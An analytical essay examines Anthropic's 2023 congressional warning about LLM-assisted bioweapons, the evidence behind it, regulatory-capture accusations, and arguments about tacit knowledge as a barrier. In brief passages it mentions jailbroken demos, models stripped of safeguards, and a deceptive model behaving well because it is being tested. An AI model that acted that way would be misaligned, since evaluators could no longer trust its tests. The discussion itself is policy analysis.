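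The candor is the most persuasive part of this. Casagrande's surprise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot can exceed his expectations and still fall short of what an attacker needs. Many people misjudged LLMs at the time, including some who had invented the methods behind them, so a biochemist's surprise was to be expected. In Hendrix's transcript of the July hearing, Bengio, one of those inventors, says that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT.

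Casagrande's independence was also partial. At the same hearing, while discussing access to social media data, Bengio suggested academic researchers as a good standard because many had no commercial ties and all had a reputation to keep. Casagrande had a reputation to keep, but he also had commercial ties. Anthropic had hired his firm, and by December several developers were working with it on further tests. He told the senators that he was "cheered" by the companies' attention to the problem and glad that they had engaged his firm. This doesn't imply that he slanted his findings, and a consultant who misleads clients about danger won't keep them for long. But his firm stood to get more work if the risk looked serious, and his account of the RAND experiment was more alarming than the figures RAND published.

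His statement also came more than four months after Amodei's. It can make the July warning more credible in hindsight, but the subcommittee didn't have it when Amodei testified.

### Speaking against interest

People tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's own interests. American courts sometimes admit hearsay of this kind, reasoning that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they think them true. Amodei told Congress under oath that AI systems like his company's could become lethal, and he asked for rules that might slow his whole industry.

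On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith illustrates how strange such a pitch sounds by imagining a door-to-door salesman who mentions a 2 to 25 percent chance that his microwaves will wipe out the human race. Smith says he would see the man out and call the FBI. He was writing about extinction, a bigger claim than Amodei's about biology, but the same reasoning applies. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a "corporate PR stunt" was "demonstrably false," because people had feared extinction from AI for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Meta, a large AI developer, would also have had reason to issue such warnings if they were simply good advertising, but it made none publicly, and its chief AI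 scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, ridiculed them.

The strength of the inference depends on how likely a company would be to give the warning without believing it. Suppose a listener initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would give such a warning 80 percent of the time. If a cynical company would do so only 10 percent of the time, because warnings hurt business, then the warning makes the odds eight to one in favor of sincerity. If warnings help business and a cynical company would give them 60 percent of the time, the odds are only four to three. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the whole argument depends on whether giving the warning hurt the company's business.

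In several ways, Amodei's warning carried little risk for Anthropic. A writer in the science magazine Undark argued that "Doomsaying is great marketing," because a technology that could end the world must be important, and businesses that ignore it will worry about being left behind. The warning also did little to put customers off Claude 2, since Amodei placed the serious danger two to three years away and said Anthropic had already added protections. It also helped explain why Anthropic existed. In his written testimony, Amodei raised the "obvious question" of why anyone who believed in such risks would build the technology. Part of his answer was that a company at the frontier was well placed to "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today."

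The rules he wanted would have cost his competitors money too. A company that already pays for careful testing loses less when the law requires everyone to test. Casagrande, who had moved to Deloitte by then, made this point approvingly at a panel recorded in Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025). He said that leading companies were spending heavily on safety while nothing stopped rivals from skipping the expense, and that common standards would end this "free rider problem" and help the responsible firms. He may well have been right, but a company that supports rules it expects to benefit from is not making a sacrifice. Others expected to lose more from regulation. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who took part in the same December forum as Casagrande, wrote in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that he still feared regulators would stifle innovation and open-source development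 in the name of safety.

A company also risks little by asking for regulation in general. Altman had suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May, but as Undark pointed out, he also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. A company's response to a particular bill is a much better test of its support for regulation, and in July 2023 there was not yet a bill of the kind Amodei wanted that he could accept or resist.

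The sentence about a "substantial slowdown" is the closest Amodei's testimony comes to a real admission against interest. He put it in writing, though a lobbyist would have had no reason to include it. He softened it in the next sentence by saying that, ideally, the standards would lead companies to race to be the first able to deploy advanced systems safely, a race in which Anthropic presumably expected to do well.

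This is decent evidence that Amodei meant what he said, but very little evidence that he was right, because sincere people often make bad forecasts. An insincere warning can also be true. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous. Motives are also hard to read from outside. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely treated this as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock market debut that could value the company at $2 trillion. If observers can't agree on whether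 a statement hurts the company or helps it, they can't infer much about the speaker's sincerity from the supposed harm.

### What a private briefing can replace

Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive," and in November 2023 it declined to tell Semafor more. Its defenders have a good reason for this, because the details are an information hazard. A list of Gryphon's questions that marked the ones a chatbot could answer would show an attacker which knowledge mattered and where to get it.

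Sella Nevo, who directs a biosecurity center at RAND and spoke on the same panel as Casagrande, compared the problem to computer security. Security researchers who find a weakness normally tell the defenders first and wait for a repair before telling the public. Nevo thought the principle carried over to biology, although biological weaknesses usually take much longer to fix. He wanted them discussed with people who could do something about them, "rather than kind of shouted from the town square." Anthropic took much the same approach in 2023. Besides giving private briefings, it started a process for telling other AI companies what it had found.

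An official in such a briefing can check much of what she is told. She can read actual questions and answers, ask how often the model got them right, learn who the experts were, and bring a government scientist who knows the subject. She may also know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as what real terrorist groups have tried and where they got stuck. Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that governments know more than it does about the plans and intentions of such groups.

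The company chooses which results to show an official. Unless she asks for the complete results, she may see the few most frightening answers without the many useless ones. She can't rerun the test afterward with her own questions. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic could not have told her how much a model added to an internet search, because it had not yet measured this. The public learns even less. The word "disquieting" was Amodei's own description of his audience's reaction, and he did not say who they were.

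Casagrande's own briefing at the White House made the danger vivid but did not measure it. According to Bloomberg Law, he arrived with a small black box of test tubes holding ingredients that an AI chatbot had told him about and that could, "if assembled correctly," cause a pandemic. The box was evidence that a chatbot could name the right ingredients and that a determined person could obtain them. It could not show whether someone without Casagrande's training could have assembled them, or whether he could have found the same list in a library.

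A briefing's value as a check depends on both who gives it and who listens. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI*, posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security in April 2026, describes an interactive, closed-door demonstration of AI models without safeguards. A Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism research center ran it, so the presenters had no model of their own to sell. But listeners may lack the expertise to ask the right questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that staff cuts early in President Trump's second term had depleted the White House's expertise in biological defense.

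In November 2023, the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require red-teaming of models that posed serious biological risks, and have a government agency audit the models and report back. This would be more reliable than private briefings because an auditor can rerun the tests while keeping the dangerous details secret, which avoids most of the conflict between secrecy and verification. In its July post, Anthropic also called for impartial third parties to evaluate national security risks, in effect acknowledging that private briefings were a stopgap.

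Anthropic also withheld more than the hazard required. On the Brookings panel, Casagrande said that much of the information people need to make good decisions about defense "is not the same that could be misused," and recommended thinking carefully about what truly had to be redacted. By that standard, Anthropic could have published the number of questions, the share that the model answered correctly, the experts' qualifications and the change from one model to the next without naming any pathogen. RAND and OpenAI published scores of this kind within months. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it described controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan, with or without Claude, and biodefense experts graded the results. Attackers could already learn from Amodei's remarks on live video that a chatbot was worth trying, so publishing only a score would not have given that away.

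### Biology as practice for other dangers

When Hawley asked what Congress should do right away, Amodei defended his testing regime partly on the grounds that it could be expanded. He called it "a scaffolding on which we can build lots of different concerns about AI systems." Lawmakers could start with tests for one danger and add tests for others, such as misinformation or a model's ability to copy itself without permission. He made the same argument about the long-term threat to humanity in his written testimony. He thought the threat's "abstract and distant nature" made it hard to legislate about directly, and that governments might do best to begin with nearer risks that would "serve as practice."

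Biology suits this purpose well because governments already treat biological weapons as their responsibility, the harm is obvious, and specialists can judge whether an answer is right. Anthropic called its biology work a "test project" and expected the same approach to help with slower-moving risks such as deception by AI models. It has since extended the approach, and says its Frontier Red Team now studies cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

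The institutions probably carry over to loss of control better than the science does. An agency with the power to inspect a model during training and block its release could use that power against any danger it knew how to test for. But Gryphon's tests measured what a model knew, and the testers had the right answers. Loss of control depends on what a model would do, and a model capable of deception might behave well because it was being tested. No one has decades of experience with AI systems that escape human control. Filters and account bans, which stop malicious customers, also do little against a model that is itself the danger.

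Some AI safety advocates make the sharper complaint that company representatives emphasize misuse over loss of control when they talk to policymakers. This could distort policy, because a senator who hears mostly about terrorists may conclude that AI is safe in American hands and that the country should build it faster, while the fear about loss of control is that AI may not be safe in anyone's hands.

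The complaint is mostly wrong about the July hearing. Amodei spent his opening statement on misuse and gave the long-term danger only a clause. But he wrote about that danger at more length, said that truly autonomous models might arrive not long after the biological risks, and told Blumenthal that he found the direction of such systems "quite concerning." Russell devoted much of his statement to the problem of control. Bengio estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of a hundred, and Blumenthal brought up machines that resist being switched off. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, commended the witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks."

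The complaint applies more strongly to what Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, said at a technology forum in Washington in May 2024. When Senator Cory Booker asked him an open-ended question about priorities, Clark said he wanted tests to make sure that AI products did not help a hostile group do harm, but thought the country could otherwise mostly rely on existing laws and testing procedures. He said the greatest risk was that America would fail to use AI. A safety advocate wrote online that Clark either cared little about losing control of AI or was not being open with policymakers. That is a harsh reading of one reply on a stage, and Kaplan had written to senators at length about controllability five months earlier. Still, Clark told a senator that there was no need for "some entirely new infrastructure," and Amodei had meant new infrastructure when he spoke of scaffolding.

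## The case that the warning could not be checked and served the company

Critics of Amodei's warning tend to make two complaints together, that nobody outside Anthropic could check the evidence and that the company stood to gain from the alarm. These are different problems, because whether outsiders can check a claim depends on whether the evidence is published, regardless of who stands to gain.

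### Evidence that outsiders could not see

In November 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published the most careful version of the complaint about evidence. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) examined a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organization, on whether some LLMs would be too dangerous to release as open-weight models. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk to see what evidence supported it.

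1a3orn judged the citations by two principles. The "principle of substitution" requires anyone who says LLMs are dangerous to have evidence that LLMs can (or will) provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" also requires evidence that missing information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn compared this to the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If missing knowledge were only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, an LLM could remove only that 0.1 percent.

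Amodei had addressed both principles. He addressed substitution when he claimed that some of the necessary knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks, and the blocker when he remarked that this helped keep people safe. But he only asserted these things, and 1a3orn complained that readers could not see what the assertions were based on.

Anthropic's blog post had the same problem. 1a3orn read its central claim, that an LLM could help a bad actor more than the internet alone, as a judgment call by an unnamed author. The blogger asked what the company meant by a "small" effect, how confident it was about the future, and whether the effect would remain if the bad actor also had textbooks and journal subscriptions. The blogger also asked whether the experts had spent 150 hours searching the internet as well as 150 hours questioning the model. Casagrande more or less answered that last question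 a month later, when he acknowledged to senators that the study could not make that comparison.

1a3orn concluded that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" that future open-weight models could add to the risk, but no sounder a basis for policy than "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart." That comparison understates the strength of the testimony a little, since Amodei gave it under oath and offered senators a private briefing. But it was close to accurate for the people 1a3orn was writing for, who would never get a briefing.

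The blogger 1a3orn criticized the published research more harshly. In what seemed to be the most-cited paper on the subject, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The study had no comparison group looking for the same information with a search engine. A follow-up paper from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested an open-weight model after removing its safeguards, again without a comparison group. 1a3orn replaced "LLMs" with "Google search" in a passage from the follow-up and pointed out that few people would accept the result as a reason to outlaw search engines.

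1a3orn argued that research can support a conclusion only if it could also have turned up evidence against it. The blogger found nothing in the chain of citations that might have shown open-weight models to be safe, except possibly the unseen data from Anthropic's study.

### The replies to 1a3orn

A researcher who co-wrote the SecureBio follow-up replied under the essay and conceded that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed having one and decided against it. The researcher also agreed that the paper did not show that the open-weight models of the day significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main point about future models. The researcher argued that LLMs are useful because they act as cheap experts. A beginner can ask an LLM the kinds of questions that a new lab member would ask a senior graduate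 student. The researcher also asked whether people who were confident that LLMs wouldn't help with bioweapons would bet that LLMs would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

This is a good answer to the simplest form of the substitution argument, because a textbook can't tell a reader what she has misunderstood. But it only addresses how much a tutor would be expected to help, and doesn't measure how much any model did. 1a3orn reasonably replied that most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask sound innocent, so closed models would answer them too, and restricting open-weight models would achieve little.

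Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had not clearly distinguished present models from future ones. The policy paper had stated that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky, and 1a3orn later admitted paying too little attention to the distinction. The same objection can be made in defense of Amodei, whose warning was mainly a forecast. But a forecast needs more evidence than a finding about the present. To check Amodei's forecast, an outsider would have needed scores for the 2023 models and for earlier ones, and Anthropic published neither.

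Another commenter, who worked at SecureBio, said that people in biosecurity form their views partly from evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The commenter admitted that this makes mistakes hard to catch, because someone can misread a secret example without anyone outside knowing. 1a3orn replied that an organization that wants laws passed based on secret information should hold itself to an unusually high standard, by explaining what evidence would change its mind and paying trusted people who disagree with it to work on the tests.

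That standard seems right, and the private briefings of 2023 did not meet it. A critic needs to have tried to explain the results away and failed, and an official finding some of them disquieting is no substitute. Andrew Ng took part in the December forum with Kaplan and Casagrande, who had seen the evidence, but he wrote the following week, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, that he had "not seen any evidence" that generative AI would greatly speed up the whole process of an attack.

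1a3orn ended by voicing a suspicion that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had got the alarming research it wanted. Open Philanthropy had supported many of the organizations in the citation chain, including SecureBio and the Center for the Governance of AI. A commenter who had worked for another of its grantees replied that the funder almost never told them what to study. It had also, the commenter noted, funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. That is fairly strong evidence that Open Philanthropy did not fund only alarming research. The studies' lack of control groups was a flaw regardless of who funded them.

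### How safety rules could favor a closed-model company

The suspicion about Anthropic is more direct because Anthropic sold a product. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The charge makes sense only if the rules Amodei wanted would hurt his competitors more than they hurt Anthropic, which they plausibly might.

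The costs of licensing and mandatory testing don't shrink with the size of the company. If the required tests cost $10 million, a developer spending $1 billion on a model would hardly notice, but a startup with $20 million in the bank might give up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes this point about the proposals that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published by July 2026. Their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb."

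Limits on open-weight models could matter even more. Anthropic sold access to a model that customers could not download, while Meta was giving its models away. Anthropic could easily comply with a law requiring developers to cut off dangerous users and withdraw dangerous models, because it already controlled access. The maker of an open-weight model could not comply once people had downloaded it.

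Amodei drew this distinction himself at the July hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, he says that a company in control of its model can change what the model is willing to do or revoke a user's access, but that after an uncontrolled release the model is "entirely out of your hands." He thought that open source was good for most of science, that smaller models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the largest open models released so far carried relatively limited risks. But he worried that the trend was "going down a very dangerous path." He wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to make guardrails that were harder to get around, though he did not ask for a ban.

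He also objected to the term "open source," which he associated with small developers making quick improvements. The models that worried him came from much larger organizations that had spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars training them. This is a fair point and weakens the charge of bullying small startups, but his description also closely fits Meta, a direct competitor.

Amodei's motives are hard to judge because the safety argument and the commercial argument support the same rule. Bengio, who was not selling an LLM, went further than Amodei at the hearing. He said that one immediate fix was to avoid releasing more large pretrained models, and that governments could ensure this. So a person could hold Amodei's view without his commercial incentives, though this doesn't show whether the view or the incentives motivated Amodei.

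### The letter to Meta and the questions about Google

The senators were worried about open models before Amodei testified. Meta had offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on a file-sharing network. On June 6, seven weeks before the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked what risk assessments Meta had done and said the company appeared to have done little to stop the model from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks, such as fraud, malware and harassment. They did not mention biological weapons, so their opposition to open release can't have started with Amodei's warning.

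Altman had testified only three weeks before the letter, however, and some people in the industry noticed. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now." He offered no evidence. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, thought that policymakers were nervous about open source because it was harder to control, while some makers of closed software saw it as competition they would like to see disappear. If he was right, policymakers and those companies could end up on the same side without coordinating.

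Blumenthal and Hawley also saw the opposite danger, writing in their letter that concentrating AI expertise in a few places "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms" and that open models could help prevent this. At the July hearing, Blumenthal warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate." He wanted to let private citizens sue as a check on this.

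Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. After Amodei confirmed its rough size, Hawley asked why nobody had publicized the investment when it happened. Amodei said he could not speak to Google's decisions. He described the relationship as mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei replied that this was "not occurring at the present time" and that he couldn't speak to future possibilities. Hawley told him that control of AI by "just a handful of companies and governments" was "a huge, huge problem."

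The exchange had no bearing on the biological evidence, and Hawley did not suggest that Google had influenced it. But it weakened one natural defense of Anthropic, that a small company founded in 2021 was hardly an incumbent trying to protect its position, because Google, one of the largest companies in the world, owned part of it.

Bengio called academic researchers without commercial ties a "very good yardstick," and the same standard can be applied to the witnesses. Later in the hearing he said that the organizations working on defenses against rogue AI should not be for-profit. Gryphon, which had Anthropic as a client, falls short of this standard. Bengio and Russell do much better, and both agreed with Amodei about the danger of open models. But neither presented biological test results of his own, so the senators had to rely on a witness with a commercial interest for that evidence.

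### Who accused the industry, and of what

Three guests at the December forum were skeptical of the alarm, for different reasons. Ng made the capture argument most directly in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He wrote that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had an interest in "hyping up fear" to bring about licensing or burdensome reporting rules, which would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought nonprofits and individuals also had incentives, such as donations and speaking fees, but allowed that some people spreading fear were sincere.

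Ng also proposed addressing the lack of evidence by having federal agencies list the steps leading to a given catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Amodei had told the senators that AI might fill in "all the missing pieces" without saying how many pieces there were. A public list would be an information hazard, but a government agency could do this privately and publish only the final estimate.

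Casado (2023), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that people were predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data." Amodei had not made that prediction about biology, but the complaint about data applies to him too. Casado also predicted that licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of startups. His own standard of evidence was not high, since he assured the senators that recent advances had "now solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, which was and still is false.

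Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, objected to the apocalyptic language around "God-like AI" and compared it to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She urged policymakers to "remain clear-eyed in the face of grandiose, uncertain claims." Yet she listed the design of new pathogens among the possible misuses of advanced AI, and thought policymakers would have to contend with the risks even though experts disagreed. She did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture, and Amodei's testimony, which included dates and qualifications, was not really her target.

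On October 29, in a post quoted by Futurism, Meta's Yann LeCun called Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and accused them of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry." In another part of the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he complained that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. That complaint is awkward for his argument because it amounts to admitting that some of the most prominent people sounding the alarm were not the lobbyists.

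LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest. Blumenthal and Hawley had noted in their letter that LeCun described open models as key to Meta's commercial success. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described tech leaders with opposing aims, all "lobbying hard" for rules that would favor them.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, so his complaint was more about state laws than biology. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration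 in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company.

LeCun later made nearly the same argument about hacking that he had made about pathogens in 2023. A US senator had called for tougher regulation in response to Anthropic's account of a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, The Decoder reported.

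### The charge in 2026

By 2026 the argument was mostly about competition from China. Sacks, who by July was co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition." According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he also objected on the podcast to labeling Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He argued that American startups were building on those models and that the label would scare them off.

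Sacks made a better argument in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down but stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, not a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. This is a fairly good test of whether a company is sincere or self-interested, because a company that slows down alone bears the burden of its own caution, while one that asks for an approval system may impose a burden on its rivals. But a company that sincerely fears a race might still refuse to slow down alone because it expects less careful rivals to overtake it.

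Other critics that month were harder to dismiss as rivals. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, warned that fear-driven safety rules could give a few dominant companies too much influence over policy. He also praised the company's performance, and he would presumably profit if he were right. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, describes lawmakers who suspected a power grab and quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

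Four consumers took a version of the charge to court, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver. The suit shows how far the suspicion had spread, but publicly asking for a waiver fits poorly with a secret conspiracy.

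Commercial interest alone also doesn't easily explain what other closed-model companies did. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia got OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, to sign a letter in July supporting open-weight models. Amodei called for mandatory testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build such models, but did not support a blanket ban. If selling closed models were enough to make a company fear open ones, OpenAI and Google should have sounded more like Anthropic. Either Anthropic was more worried about safety than they were, or it had more to lose.

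### How much a company's warning should count

Self-interest doesn't prove that Amodei was wrong, but it does affect how much his warning should have changed a listener's mind. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then hears an alarming report. To update her belief, she multiplies her odds by how many times more likely she would be to hear such a report if the danger were real than if it were not. If the report is four times as likely when the danger is real, her odds become 4 to 4, or a 50 percent chance. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, they become 1.5 to 4, or about a 27 percent chance.

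Suppose an expert who tests the model will be alarmed 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. If someone with no stake in the answer picks one expert and reports whatever that expert concludes, an alarming report is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. But if the company consults three experts, who reach their conclusions independently, and tells the senator only about the most worried one, the chance that at least one is alarmed is 99 percent if the danger is real and 49 percent if it isn't. An alarming report is then only about twice as likely if the danger is real.

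The company also writes the summary. Suppose it still reports something worrying a third of the time when all three experts are calm. The chance of an alarming report when there is no danger then rises to 66 percent, and such a report is now only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real.

| How the report reaches the senator | Chance of alarm if the danger is real | Chance of alarm if it is not | Ratio | Her belief afterward |
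|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider picks one expert and passes on the conclusion | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| The company consults three experts and reports the most worried | 99% | 49% | 2 | 34% |
| The company also makes a third of the calm results sound alarming | 99% | 66% | 1.5 | 27% |

The experts are equally good in all three rows, and none of the rows requires anyone to lie. Founders who sincerely fear AI might choose worried experts and emphasize their most alarming findings without realizing it. There is no evidence that Anthropic picked its results this way, but the senators could not rule it out because Amodei did not tell them how many experts there were or whether they agreed.

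If a company would issue the same warning whatever its experts found, the ratio is one and the senator should stay at 20 percent. 1a3orn made this point about research that could never have come out the other way. Amodei's warning was better evidence than that, because Gryphon could have reported that the models were useless, and Casagrande later said that he would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier. When the danger is a large-scale biological attack, even a rise from 20 to 27 percent is a good reason to pay for a proper experiment, though it is weak support for a licensing system.

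The same arithmetic limits how much the critics can conclude from Amodei's motives. A self-interested company is more likely to raise a false alarm, which pushes the ratio down toward one. The ratio would fall below one only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and none of the critics gave a reason to think so. A senator who decided that the whole testimony was lobbying should therefore have returned to her original estimate of 20 percent, not zero. She would still have needed to find out from someone else how hard it is to make a biological weapon.

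## The case that practical barriers were underrated

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an associate professor at George Mason University, had spent years studying how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Before ChatGPT existed, she argued in a 2012 article and a 2015 book, both called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, that it is much harder than most officials believe and that getting information is not the hardest part. Amodei had described his forecast as "a straightforward extrapolation." In November 2023, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained to Semafor that people imagine the future of a new technology as "linear and straightforward" and forget the difficulties of the people who have to use it.

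### What the weapons scientists remembered

With a colleague, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet biological weapons programs. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that officials based their view of biological weapons on nuclear weapons. A country can't build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get. Biological materials and equipment have ordinary medical and industrial uses, so people concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

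Her interviews suggested that the scarce resource was skill. Veterans of the American program told her they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons, even though it recruited from universities like Harvard and MIT. The Soviet Union staffed a new institute in the 1970s with leading virologists, who still spent about five years learning the work, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Skill with one agent helped little with another, so a group that failed and switched agents mostly had to start over. By her count, only these two countries ever succeeded, and even their success was limited.

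Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He thought it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or another specialist they would have to find. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

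This is a reason to be cautious about experts' impressions, since experts can forget how much they know. But it is only modest evidence about the real difficulty, because asking someone to list every obstacle tends to make any project sound harder.

### What written instructions leave out

The skill she means is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. For example, biologists sometimes say their cells look happy, which a trained person can see at a glance but can't easily explain to a beginner.

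Her clearest example comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire's quality that Western scientists could not match, and some in the West suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts his method. Both groups hung the sapphire from a greased thread, but the Soviets used oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. Even after watching him do it, the British needed about a year to get the same results.

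In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no single person can hold all the tacit knowledge a weapons program needs. Some of it is held by individuals, who may not know they have it. Some is shared by a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work.

The best evidence for this comes from a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that was ordered to produce an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. According to her podcast account, the factory received a sample and 400 pages of documentation, but its staff failed for two years. The designers then came to work beside them, and it took three more years to produce a successful weapon, which differed from the original. The staff were professionals with state support, and their instructions were far better than any chatbot could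 have written in 2023.

Secrecy makes these practical barriers worse. A secret program keeps its members apart, so someone who is stuck may not know that a colleague has the answer. Its leaders also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones. South Africa's program, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

If this is right, an LLM that answers every question correctly removes only a small part of the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that someone with all the missing knowledge would still be far from having the technical capability for an attack, but in his written testimony Amodei went directly from the knowledge to the capability.

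Oddly, she and Amodei agree that knowledge is the main barrier. They disagree about whether words can carry it.

The history is also a limited guide to the future. There have been few programs, and the podcast's host worried that many had failed because cults and dictators are bad at running laboratories, in which case a better-managed group might succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the failed groups had also started with almost no relevant expertise. That explains the failures well, but it's awkward for her wider argument, because expertise is what Amodei feared an LLM would supply.

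### Unpredictable agents and a missing baseline

Michael Montague, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Semafor that even after someone has produced a pathogen, nobody can predict how it will behave in a human population once released. Virologists had studied COVID-19 more intensely than almost any other disease and still couldn't reliably say what each new strain would do.

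The unpredictability of an outbreak is a good reason for a government that wants a dependable weapon to choose a different one. It is much less reassuring about people who don't care whom they harm, since an outbreak can turn out either milder or worse than they intended.

Alexander Titus, who sat on the same December 2023 panel as Casagrande, had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology and now led a research group at the University of Southern California that tested AI in the life sciences. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, Titus (2023) asked senators not to treat AI in biology as a single risk. Chatbots make existing knowledge easier to reach. Biological design tools, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, are specialized programs that help scientists engineer proteins and other biological systems. He thought any dangers from the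 two would look different and need different rules.

Titus did not dismiss the danger from chatbots. He had spoken to many people who were red-teaming LLMs, and every assessment he had seen found that the models could pull together information useful for an attack. Each time, he asked how much of that information was already on the internet, but as far as he knew, nobody had compared the models' output with what was online. Casagrande's statement for the same panel described such a comparison, the RAND experiment, so senators who read both statements got different answers about whether one existed.

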